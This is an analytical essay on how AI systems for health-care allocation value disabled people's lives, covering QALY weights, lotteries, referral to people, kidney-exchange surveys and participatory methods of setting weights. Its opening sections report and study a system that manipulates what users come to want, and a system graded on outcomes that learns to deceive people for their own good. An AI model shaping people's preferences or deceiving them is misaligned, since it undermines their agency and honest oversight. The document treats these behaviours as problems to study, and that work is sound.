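The problem arises because the system affects the answers it is learning from. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences whether it is respecting their agency or "shaping what humans come to want". C and D are identical when compared on satisfaction points alone.

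Other recent papers name the same danger. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's aims gradually become its users' wishes. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) defines a "manipulation externality" as the effect of one agent strategically altering the process that produces another's preferences. This definition excludes most ordinary changes of mind. For example, a woman who cares less about trains after making friends in her street hasn't been manipulated, even if her score rises by the same amount.

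Preventing programme D is harder than identifying it. One option is to reward the system only for short-term results, so that it gains little from slowly changing what people expect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* finds that the length of time over which a system optimises can affect this incentive, but that limiting it offers only partial protection. It would also discourage useful long-term work, since a system rewarded only for the next week's results gains nothing from building a lift that takes two years.

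Kanwal and Tran would let a system improve people's wellbeing only within certain limits. One limit is that the person's dissatisfaction with how things have gone must be below a set level at the end of the period. D passes that test because by then its users no longer want to travel and so have little to regret. Kanwal and Tran also want a system to leave people more able to act. This is a better test, because C makes new journeys possible and D does not. Ruan similarly asks whether people have real options, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims.

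A much stricter rule would allow an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This would probably block D, because the woman who still wants to travel would object. But it would also block the trial month in a flat for the man in the institution if one possible version of him would rather not be disturbed. Kanwal and Tran point out that this rule would often recommend doing nothing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

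### Discounting contentment

The developer might conclude that satisfied disabled people have simply adapted, and tell the system to take a point off their scores. The years in programme A would then be worth 5 points each instead of 6, and A's total would fall from 600 to 500. B, at 560, would come first again, and the system would let disabled people die because of a correction meant to protect them. Any deduction above 0.4 points would have the same effect.

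Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that people's preferences can adapt to oppressive conditions, and that a system that optimises those preferences may make things worse. They add that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in what people value from illegitimate ones. A fixed deduction avoids that difficulty by treating every contented disabled person as mistaken. Any usable criteria for identifying suspect preferences must include the person's options, which a satisfaction score doesn't record.

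If the system ignored reports and were instead rewarded whenever a deaf person accepted a cochlear implant, it would have a reason to exaggerate how well implants work. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system graded purely on outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. They call this the mirror image of flattery, in which a system deceives people to win their approval. They therefore think honesty should be a constraint that a system can't trade for a better result.

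Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating people's reported preferences as information about what matters, not as the thing to maximise. A planner could then use satisfaction as evidence that the lives in programme A are worth extending, and check separately whether the people in programme C can now catch a train. Somebody would still have to decide how to compare the two.

### Giving every added year the same value

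A rule against discounting life extension makes the system fund A, because each added year counts equally and A adds 100 years while B adds 80. This holds whatever anyone thinks of life with the disability.

The rule has the same drawback as with Beth's treatments: it ignores how good the added years are. Suppose programme A2 would give the same ten disabled people nine more years each in full health, and all ten would prefer it to A. A scores 85.1 evLYs and A2 scores 76.6, so they get A. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* cites a proof that any ranking based on equal value for life extension will sometimes reject an option that everybody prefers. It also reports that such measures can assign a negative value to longer survival on a new standard treatment, particularly for disabled people.

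The paper's alternative is generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE), which divides the value of a year by the value of the person's usual quality of life before the illness:

value of each added year = W(quality during that year) ÷ W(usual quality before the illness)

W converts a quality weight into how much people value that level of health. If programme A leaves its patients at their usual 0.7, the two values are equal and each added year counts as 1. A then scores 100 and B scores 80. If W is proportional to the quality weight, each healthy year in A2 counts as 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43, so A2 scores about 129 and the system gives the ten people what they want.

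GRACE does better than the evLY on these figures, but it protects disabled people only under certain assumptions about how they and others feel about risks to their health. Because GRACE divides by a person's usual quality of life, a slight improvement receives an enormous score when that figure is close to zero. The division no longer makes sense for a patient whose condition has a negative weight. GRACE also does little for programme C, whose score rises only from 20 to about 29 if its users start at 0.7.

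### A range of weights

The health service could give the system a range instead of a single weight. If the public rates life with the disability at 0.70 and people who live with it rate it at 0.95, programme A is worth between 70 and 95 QALYs, while B is worth 80. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such intervals when people's values don't produce a complete ranking. The system can then report that the figures don't rank either programme above the other.

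It still needs a rule for choosing, and two sensible ones disagree:

- **Best worst case.** A might produce only 70, while B is sure to produce 80, so the system funds B.
- **Smallest possible regret.** Funding B could waste 15 QALYs, if the weight is 0.95. Funding A could waste at most 10, if the weight is 0.70. So the system funds A.

Caution about the weight can therefore disadvantage disabled people, because a system that always assumes the worst case will use the lowest weight in the range whenever it considers extending their lives.

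Li and colleagues applied the worst-case approach to a different uncertainty, how fast lung cancer develops. In most of their simulations with altered rates of progression, the cautious version produced more QALYs than the standard model, but it also recommended more scans and caused more false alarms. It did best when the range of possible errors was moderate. They kept the quality weights fixed, so a system can be robust in their sense and still have a badly wrong disability weight.

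A range of weights can also be too wide to be useful. If the health service allowed everything from 0 to 1, the system could hardly ever rank extending a disabled person's life against anything else. A range that is too narrow may leave out the views of the people whose opinion is in dispute. Someone has to set the limits, and their choice will often decide the result.

### Lotteries and reserved shares

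A lottery gives the ten people in programme A some chance, no matter how the system rates their lives. Jain and colleagues base their argument for a lottery on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. If two people have equal claims to a kidney, giving it to one because of a slight difference in expected benefit ignores the other's claim. Broome thinks a person with a weaker claim should get a smaller chance, but still some chance.

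If each of the 18 people gets one lottery ticket, programme A has a 10 in 18 chance of being funded. With a weight of 0.70, the lottery produces an average of 74.4 QALYs, 5.6 fewer than always funding B. If the weight is really 0.95, the average is 88.3, which is 8.3 more than always funding B.

If programme C were added to the lottery with a ticket for each of its 100 users, it would win about 85% of the time, even though none of them would die without it. The health service would have to give them tickets that count for less, which means deciding how a claim to use the railway compares with a claim to ten more years of life. Using QALYs to decide how much each ticket counts would bring back the disability weight that the lottery was meant to avoid.

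Another objection, from the philosopher Brad Hooker, is that a lottery can produce a terrible result when claims differ greatly. In Jain and colleagues' version of his example, a patient with a 1% chance of surviving might win a kidney over one with a 99% chance. They answer by giving some of the places outright to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots only among those near the cut-off. In one of their simulations, the share of people rejected by every decision-maker fell by more than 20% when 2% of the expected benefit was sacrificed. The loss is small, but the simulation assumed that the strength of each claim was known apart from a little random error. A disability weight that is too low would instead lower every disabled patient's claim, perhaps below the range that qualifies for the lottery.

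Reserved shares give a more predictable result. Over 18 budgets, funding programmes like A ten times and programmes like B eight times would produce 1,340 QALYs at a weight of 0.70, compared with 1,440 from always funding B. The health service could also reserve every fifth budget for removing barriers. Four Bs and one C produce 340 QALYs, while five Bs produce 400, so the reserved share reduces the measured benefit by 15%.

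Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with Ethiopia's health ministry in *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia*. Their tool chooses sites for new health posts so that as many people as possible can walk to one within two hours. Planners can give each district a target share of the new posts, such as a larger share for districts where more women give birth at home without help. Without these targets, at least one district always got no new posts. Adding them made coverage grow somewhat less, but the difference shrank as the budget increased.

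The Ethiopian results are a proof of concept, not official policy. Districts are easier to work with than disabilities, because each site is in exactly one district, while a person may be both deaf and a wheelchair user. Shares also don't work when the resource can't be divided, as when a region has money for only one post for two districts or a hospital has one liver for two patients.

### Minimums that a larger total can't override

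The health service could instead guarantee everyone a minimum, such as being able to leave home and reach a doctor. The system would have to meet that guarantee first and could maximise QALYs only with what was left. Ruan proposes minimums of this kind and would use totals only above them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI for allocating health care, similarly recommends building explicit fairness constraints into the optimisation, because the largest total may not be fairly distributed.

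Whether the minimum is a constraint or part of the score can affect which programme the system funds. If the health service deducted 30 points for failing to remove the barriers, programme B would still score 50 and C only 20, so the system would fund B. Only a deduction of more than 60 points would change that. If the minimum were a constraint, the system could not fund B until it had funded C.

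Under the constraint, eight people die so that 100 can use the station. Many disabled people would reject that choice. The health service could avoid it by also guaranteeing life-saving treatment, but then it would have promised A, B and C with only enough money for one. Kazeev and Phan's answer to such conflicts is that an AI assistant can always decline a request, but a system that declines to spend a health budget lets all 18 people die. Guaranteed minimums therefore work best when the health service can afford all of them.

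### Referring disputed cases to people

The system could make the easy decisions and refer a case to people whenever the ranking depends on a disputed weight. To check this, it would work out the weight at which the choice turns:

turning point = years added by B ÷ years added by A

With a disputed range of 0.70 to 0.95, the result depends on how many people B would save:

| People saved by B | Turning point | What the system does |
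|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | Funds A |
| 8 | 0.8 | Refers the choice to people |
| 10 | 1.0 | Funds B |

The last row shows a serious flaw. When both programmes would save ten people, the system chooses the non-disabled group without asking anyone, because every weight in the range is below 1. The same would happen with the two patients who need a liver. Referral therefore needs either a rule against discounting life extension or a range that goes up to 1. Programme C also needs its own trigger for referral, because its score is 20 at every weight in the range.

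Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that when a choice is hard, a good AI assistant helps the person understand the options and leaves the decision to them, without pretending to know which is better. That works well for a deaf woman considering an implant, but it is less reassuring when a committee decides which other people will live. If the committee's members share the bias that Mor and colleagues found among doctors and students, referring the decision to them would only replace the bias in the metric's weights with their own. Referral would also take time, which an intensive care unit may not have.

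A system can also override people's decisions after taking them as input. Choo and colleagues' tool can start from a plan drawn up by local experts, keep some of their sites and choose the rest itself. In 25 districts, the combined plan covered more people than either the experts' plan or the tool's own. But the tool scores every plan by its coverage, so if the experts had picked a site because the building was accessible, the tool could replace it with one that was slightly closer to more people.

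### Weights that a choice implies

Defenders of explicit weights reply that none of these remedies removes weights. A committee that funds B has acted as if a disabled person's year were worth less than 0.8 of anyone else's, even if nobody wrote the figure down. A written weight is easier to correct. The health service could change 0.70 to 0.85 and recalculate every affected decision the same day, which it couldn't do with the private opinions of fifty committees.

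This is a good argument against secrecy, but a choice implies a particular weight only if the committee was trying to maximise weighted years, and many critics of the QALY object to that aim. A committee might have funded B because its patients had waited longer. Another might always save the larger number of people, and would fund A here without any opinion about quality of life.

The argument holds for a system that does maximise a total, and it suggests a simple safeguard. With every decision, the health service could publish the weight at which its choice would have changed: "We funded B. We would have funded A if the weight for this disability had been above 0.8." Disabled people would then know which figure to challenge and how far it would have to move. They would learn nothing about programme C, because its main benefits have no figure to correct.

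## Letting the people affected set the weights: kidney allocation and public input

Publishing the weight that decided a case lets disabled people see which number to challenge, but it doesn't settle whose opinions should determine the new one. One option is to base the weights on the public's opinions and build them into the system. Researchers have tried this with kidney allocation.

### A survey that sets kidney priorities

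Many people with kidney failure know someone who would give them a kidney but isn't a medical match. In a kidney exchange, such pairs trade donors, so one patient's donor gives to a stranger whose own donor gives to someone else. Algorithms choose the trades in several countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and committees often set the priorities. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tested a way to get priorities from the public instead.

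The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person named four facts about a patient that should affect priority and four that shouldn't. Age came up 80 times as something that should count, though the instructions had used it as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, came up 53 times, and health problems unrelated to the kidneys 44 times. The researchers kept these three factors and dropped the fourth, having dependants, which came up 18 times.

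Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70, had taken one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and everyone judged all 28. A statistical model turned the choices into scores:

chance that people choose patient A over patient B = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

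The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer scored 0.236. The model predicts that people would choose the healthy patient 1 ÷ 1.236 = 81% of the time. People may have agreed on the order while thinking the difference was slight, so we can't infer from the scores that they thought the other patient's life was worth about a quarter as much.

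For this reason, Freedman and colleagues designed their algorithm to find the largest possible number of transplants and use the scores only to break ties. In simulations of five years of matching, it matched about 62% of patients, the same as an algorithm without scores. But it matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. The change mostly affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient.

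The researchers also tried scores that kept the same order but ranged only from 1 to 0.993, and the results hardly changed. So in a tie-break, a disability that lowered a patient's score by a thousandth of a point could hurt their chances about as much as one that lowered it by half a point.

Neither survey included questions about disability, and Freedman and colleagues don't report whether any respondent was disabled or had kidney disease. But respondents gave lower priority to patients with an unchosen health problem unrelated to their kidneys, a description that fits many disabilities. The researchers call their work a proof of concept and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and hospital staff in setting the weights.

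### Language models and the coin toss

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same 28 pairs, along with choices from other kidney studies. Newer models may behave differently.

The models agreed with people about the best and worst candidates but weighed patients' traits more rigidly. People usually put age ahead of drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. In a separate set of 14 choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, while models departed from their own usual answers about 0.2% to 6% of the time.

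The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in many kinds of cases, but the models rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference to most models. This matters for the two patients who need a liver, because a coin toss would give the disabled patient an equal chance. A model that always picks one patient can deny the other treatment because of a very slight preference.

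These cases didn't mention disability either. But when people were divided over a choice, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a transplant would add and the hours the patient could work afterwards. Both can count against disabled patients. People cared more about how long a patient had been waiting.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on the choices of 132 people. The best model's accuracy at predicting those people's other choices rose from 58% to 77%. When allowed to flip a coin, the trained models began to do so, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped. Better imitation wouldn't necessarily help disabled patients, since a model that copied these people perfectly would also copy any prejudice they had.

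### Why a representative sample may not help

About one in six people in the world has a significant disability, according to figures in Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*. Suppose a survey of 100 people reflects this and includes 16 disabled respondents. The other 84 give a year with a certain disability an average weight of 0.70. If the disabled respondents agree, the result is 0.70. If they say 0.90 instead, it is:

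(84 × 0.70 + 16 × 0.90) ÷ 100 = 0.732

The 16 respondents' answers differed from the others' by 0.20 but moved the average by only about 0.03. When the health service must choose between saving ten disabled people and saving eight non-disabled people, it funds the ten only if the weight is above 0.8. Even if all 16 had answered 1, the average would be 0.748, so their answers could not change the decision. Surveying 10,000 people wouldn't help, because the proportions would be the same.

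The 16 will also have many different disabilities. If only two of them have the disability in question, and only those two say 0.90, the average is 0.704.

Voting has the same weakness. If 51 of the 84 non-disabled respondents vote to save the eight, they win, even if everyone else votes the other way. The weight is supposed to describe life with the disability, and most of the 84 would have to guess what that is like, though someone who thinks taxpayers should decide how to spend a common fund might still accept the result.

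### Asking people who live with the condition

The simplest alternative is to take the weight only from people who have the disability. In the example, that weight is 0.90, so the system funds the ten disabled people by 90 QALYs to 80. A gap this large between the weights is realistic, since dialysis patients and healthy people differed by almost as much in the older study. The drawback is that curing the disability for a year would count as a gain of only 0.10 QALYs instead of 0.30, so patients might reasonably want to give separate figures for longer life and for a cure.

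They may not agree on either figure. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, ran a similar exercise on language instead of health. They recruited 110 disabled people in seven groups, and each group read a short story by GPT-4o about a character with their own kind of disability. Participants marked anything they found ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people, then explained the problem and suggested new wording. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement ranged from 0.18 in the reduced mobility group to 0.40 in the intellectual or learning disabilities group.

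Smith and colleagues combined the answers by keeping every phrase that at least two people had marked for a similar reason. This works for an editor, who can easily ignore a suggestion, but not for a health service that needs one number.

Next, they showed these combined notes and a set by GPT-4o to 106 other disabled people, who at first believed that both sets came from AI. Readers agreed with each set about equally often, but 44% preferred GPT-4o's notes overall and 23% preferred the human ones. Developers still need to ask disabled people despite this result. Readers mainly liked the AI's consistency and accessible style, GPT-4o had also helped to draft the human set, and without the disabled readers nobody would have known whether the AI's notes were any good.

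### Separate results and group votes

An agency could instead survey everyone and publish each group's answers separately. Phutane and colleagues collected ratings of 200 social media comments from 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and several AI models. On a ten-point scale of ableism, the average scores for the 175 ableist comments included these:

| Who rated the comments | Average ableism rating |
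|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 |

Combining the two human groups in proportion to their share of the population would give an average of about 6.34. Llama would then seem to overrate ableism by a full point, although its rating is within 0.2 of disabled people's own. A developer who had only the combined figure might try to correct this and move the model's ratings away from those of the people the comments targeted.

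Reporting the two groups' figures separately shows that they disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement. If the health service gave the groups equal influence, each disabled respondent would count 5.25 times as much as each of the others. The weight would then be 0.80, at which the two programmes tie. Someone has to justify that extra influence, and the best justification is that disabled people know more about the matter and have more at stake.

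In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people affected by an algorithm vote on each decision through models of their views. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, an American charity whose volunteers take surplus food to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations took part. In the first session, each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, described by eight factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. A model learned each person's priorities from these choices, and participants could also write their own rules.

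When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients. A recipient gets more points the higher a model ranks it, and the one with the most points goes to the top of the list that staff see. In tests on past donations, the method distributed food more fairly than human dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency. Participants also trusted it and considered it fair.

Under this method, a compromise that many people rank second can win. But if disabled people made up 16% of the voters and every vote counted equally, they could still lose every decision on which they disagreed with the rest. The charity may also have succeeded partly because the participants chosen all had a direct connection with the service.

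### Vetoes and negotiated settlements

A veto protects a minority more strongly. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested something close to one in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but had no quota for disabled people. The researchers turned the most widely accepted proposals into a "constitution", a written list of principles for training a language model.

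A computer sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. Each proposal's score was the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

A proposal effectively needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. Suppose 98% of non-disabled people and 20% of disabled people agree with a proposal. If the two groups were non-disabled and disabled people, the score would be 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.20, and the proposal would fail. But the computer grouped people by their votes on many different questions. If disabled people were spread evenly across both groups, agreement in each would be about 86% and the score would be 0.73. The proposal would then pass, because a minority has a veto only if the method treats it as a group.

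*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection seems right for disabled people but less so for the two voting groups, since either group could block a proposal.

Even so, the public's list included a principle that Anthropic's own list lacked, telling the model to favour answers that disabled people would find accessible and that adapt to their needs. In a standard test of social bias, the model trained on the public's list was less biased than the comparison model in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The two models' language and maths scores were about the same.

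However, people can agree on a principle like this more easily than on a budget, because agreeing on the principle doesn't require anyone to give anything up. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, but they say such trade-offs will need much more human input.

A veto can also leave a decision unmade. If disabled people reject a weight of 0.73 and everyone else rejects 0.90, the agency may keep its old figure. The two sides might do better to negotiate a compromise, such as counting every added year as 1 while still giving a cure its full 0.30. The nearest real case of such a negotiation is Tennessee's ventilator plan, where the state rewrote several rules after disability organisations complained. Discrimination law gave those organisations some bargaining power, which survey respondents don't have.

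### Finding out the reasons

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, so serious disagreements between groups can look like differences of taste. Suppose a survey respondent rates paraplegia at 0.70 because he thinks he would have to leave his job, but the survey records only the rating. A colleague who uses a wheelchair could tell him that she still works there, or that she left because the building had no lift. Either answer might change his rating, and the second would also suggest spending the money on a lift.

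Phutane and colleagues asked disabled people to explain their ableism ratings, and the answers showed how much a score alone can miss. One commenter complained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Claude rated the comment 6.6 for ableism, while disabled people rated it 1.33 and explained that it was criticizing ableism. In a further study, 40 disabled people judged the models' explanations and often found them vague or condescending. Some wanted explanations that would help the person who made an ableist comment understand the harm.

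Huang and colleagues' participants could vote on each other's proposals but couldn't discuss them, so they deliberated in a limited way at most. Devlin and colleagues' slower interview about health weights gave people time to reflect, but the respondents didn't meet disabled people and hear their reasons. A trial that randomly assigned some respondents to do so would be more useful. It would also need to check whether confident non-disabled speakers dominated the discussion.

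### A checklist for researchers and a duty for governments

Lundberg's framework for finding ableism in health-state values, which ISPOR published, gives researchers a question to ask about each of five concerns. In paraphrase:

| Concern | Question for the researcher |
|---|---|
| The medical model of disability isn't objective | What evidence do I have that the condition lowers quality of life, and not physical or social barriers? |
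| Not all disabled people want to be non-disabled | How far do I treat the non-disabled body and mind as the ideal? |
| Imagining a disability isn't the same as having one | Am I treating non-disabled people's guesses as disabled people's experience? |
| Prejudice and inaccessible surroundings affect people's answers | Would the values differ in another place or at another time? |
| Studies under-represent disabled people of colour | Does my method fairly include people who face several kinds of disadvantage? |

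The concern about prejudice applies to disabled respondents too. Someone who has absorbed other people's low opinion of disability, or who lives in a town without ramps, may rate life with a disability lower than they would elsewhere. Patients' weights therefore need the same scrutiny as the public's.

The framework sets no standard for the answers, so a researcher could answer all five questions honestly and still use the public's weights. Lundberg thinks the main solution is to involve more disabled people in research and health policy, including when officials choose the method of measurement.

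International law already requires something like this of governments. Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires states to consult closely with disabled people, explicitly including children, and actively involve them in decisions about issues that concern them, through the organisations that represent them. The committee that monitors the treaty distinguishes organisations that disabled people lead from charities that other people run on their behalf.

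Choosing a disability weight for a public health system seems to fall squarely within that duty. But a duty to consult doesn't give the people consulted a veto, and a government can listen carefully and still choose 0.70. The treaty also binds states, not AI companies, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

### Who takes part, and when

Organisations can represent some disabled people and miss others. NICE didn't catch its mistake with the frailty scale because none of the charities it consulted specialised in learning disability or autism. A national organisation led by wheelchair users might know a lot about ramps but little about dementia. An agency needs to check which conditions its weights cover and whether it has heard from people with each one.

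Some people can't take part without support. Smith and colleagues had a group for intellectual and learning disabilities, but every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, so few can have had severe intellectual disabilities. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone who was unfamiliar with generative AI. Online surveys like these are cheap, but they favour people who read easily and have a suitable computer. Reaching others may require simpler materials, a communication aid, or a supporter who knows the person well. A supporter can also influence the answers, particularly one who works for the institution where the person lives.

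Consultation can also come too late, after the options have been set. In Freedman and colleagues' second survey, people had to choose one of two patients using the three facts provided. They couldn't ask how long each had been waiting or say that the choice should be random. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which examines algorithms that assign students to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice. A family can rank the available schools but can't use the ranking to say that it wanted all of them to be better.

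ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* recommends bringing people in early enough to influence decisions, and then telling them what their contribution changed. ECNL has tested its approach with the social media platform Discord and with the City of Amsterdam, which was developing bicycles with an AI image-recognition system.

The programme of lifts and ramps shows why the timing matters. Even if the health service let all 100 disabled users set the disability weight, the programme would still score 20 QALYs, because its score doesn't depend on that weight. To change the score, the users would have to be involved when the health service decides what to count.
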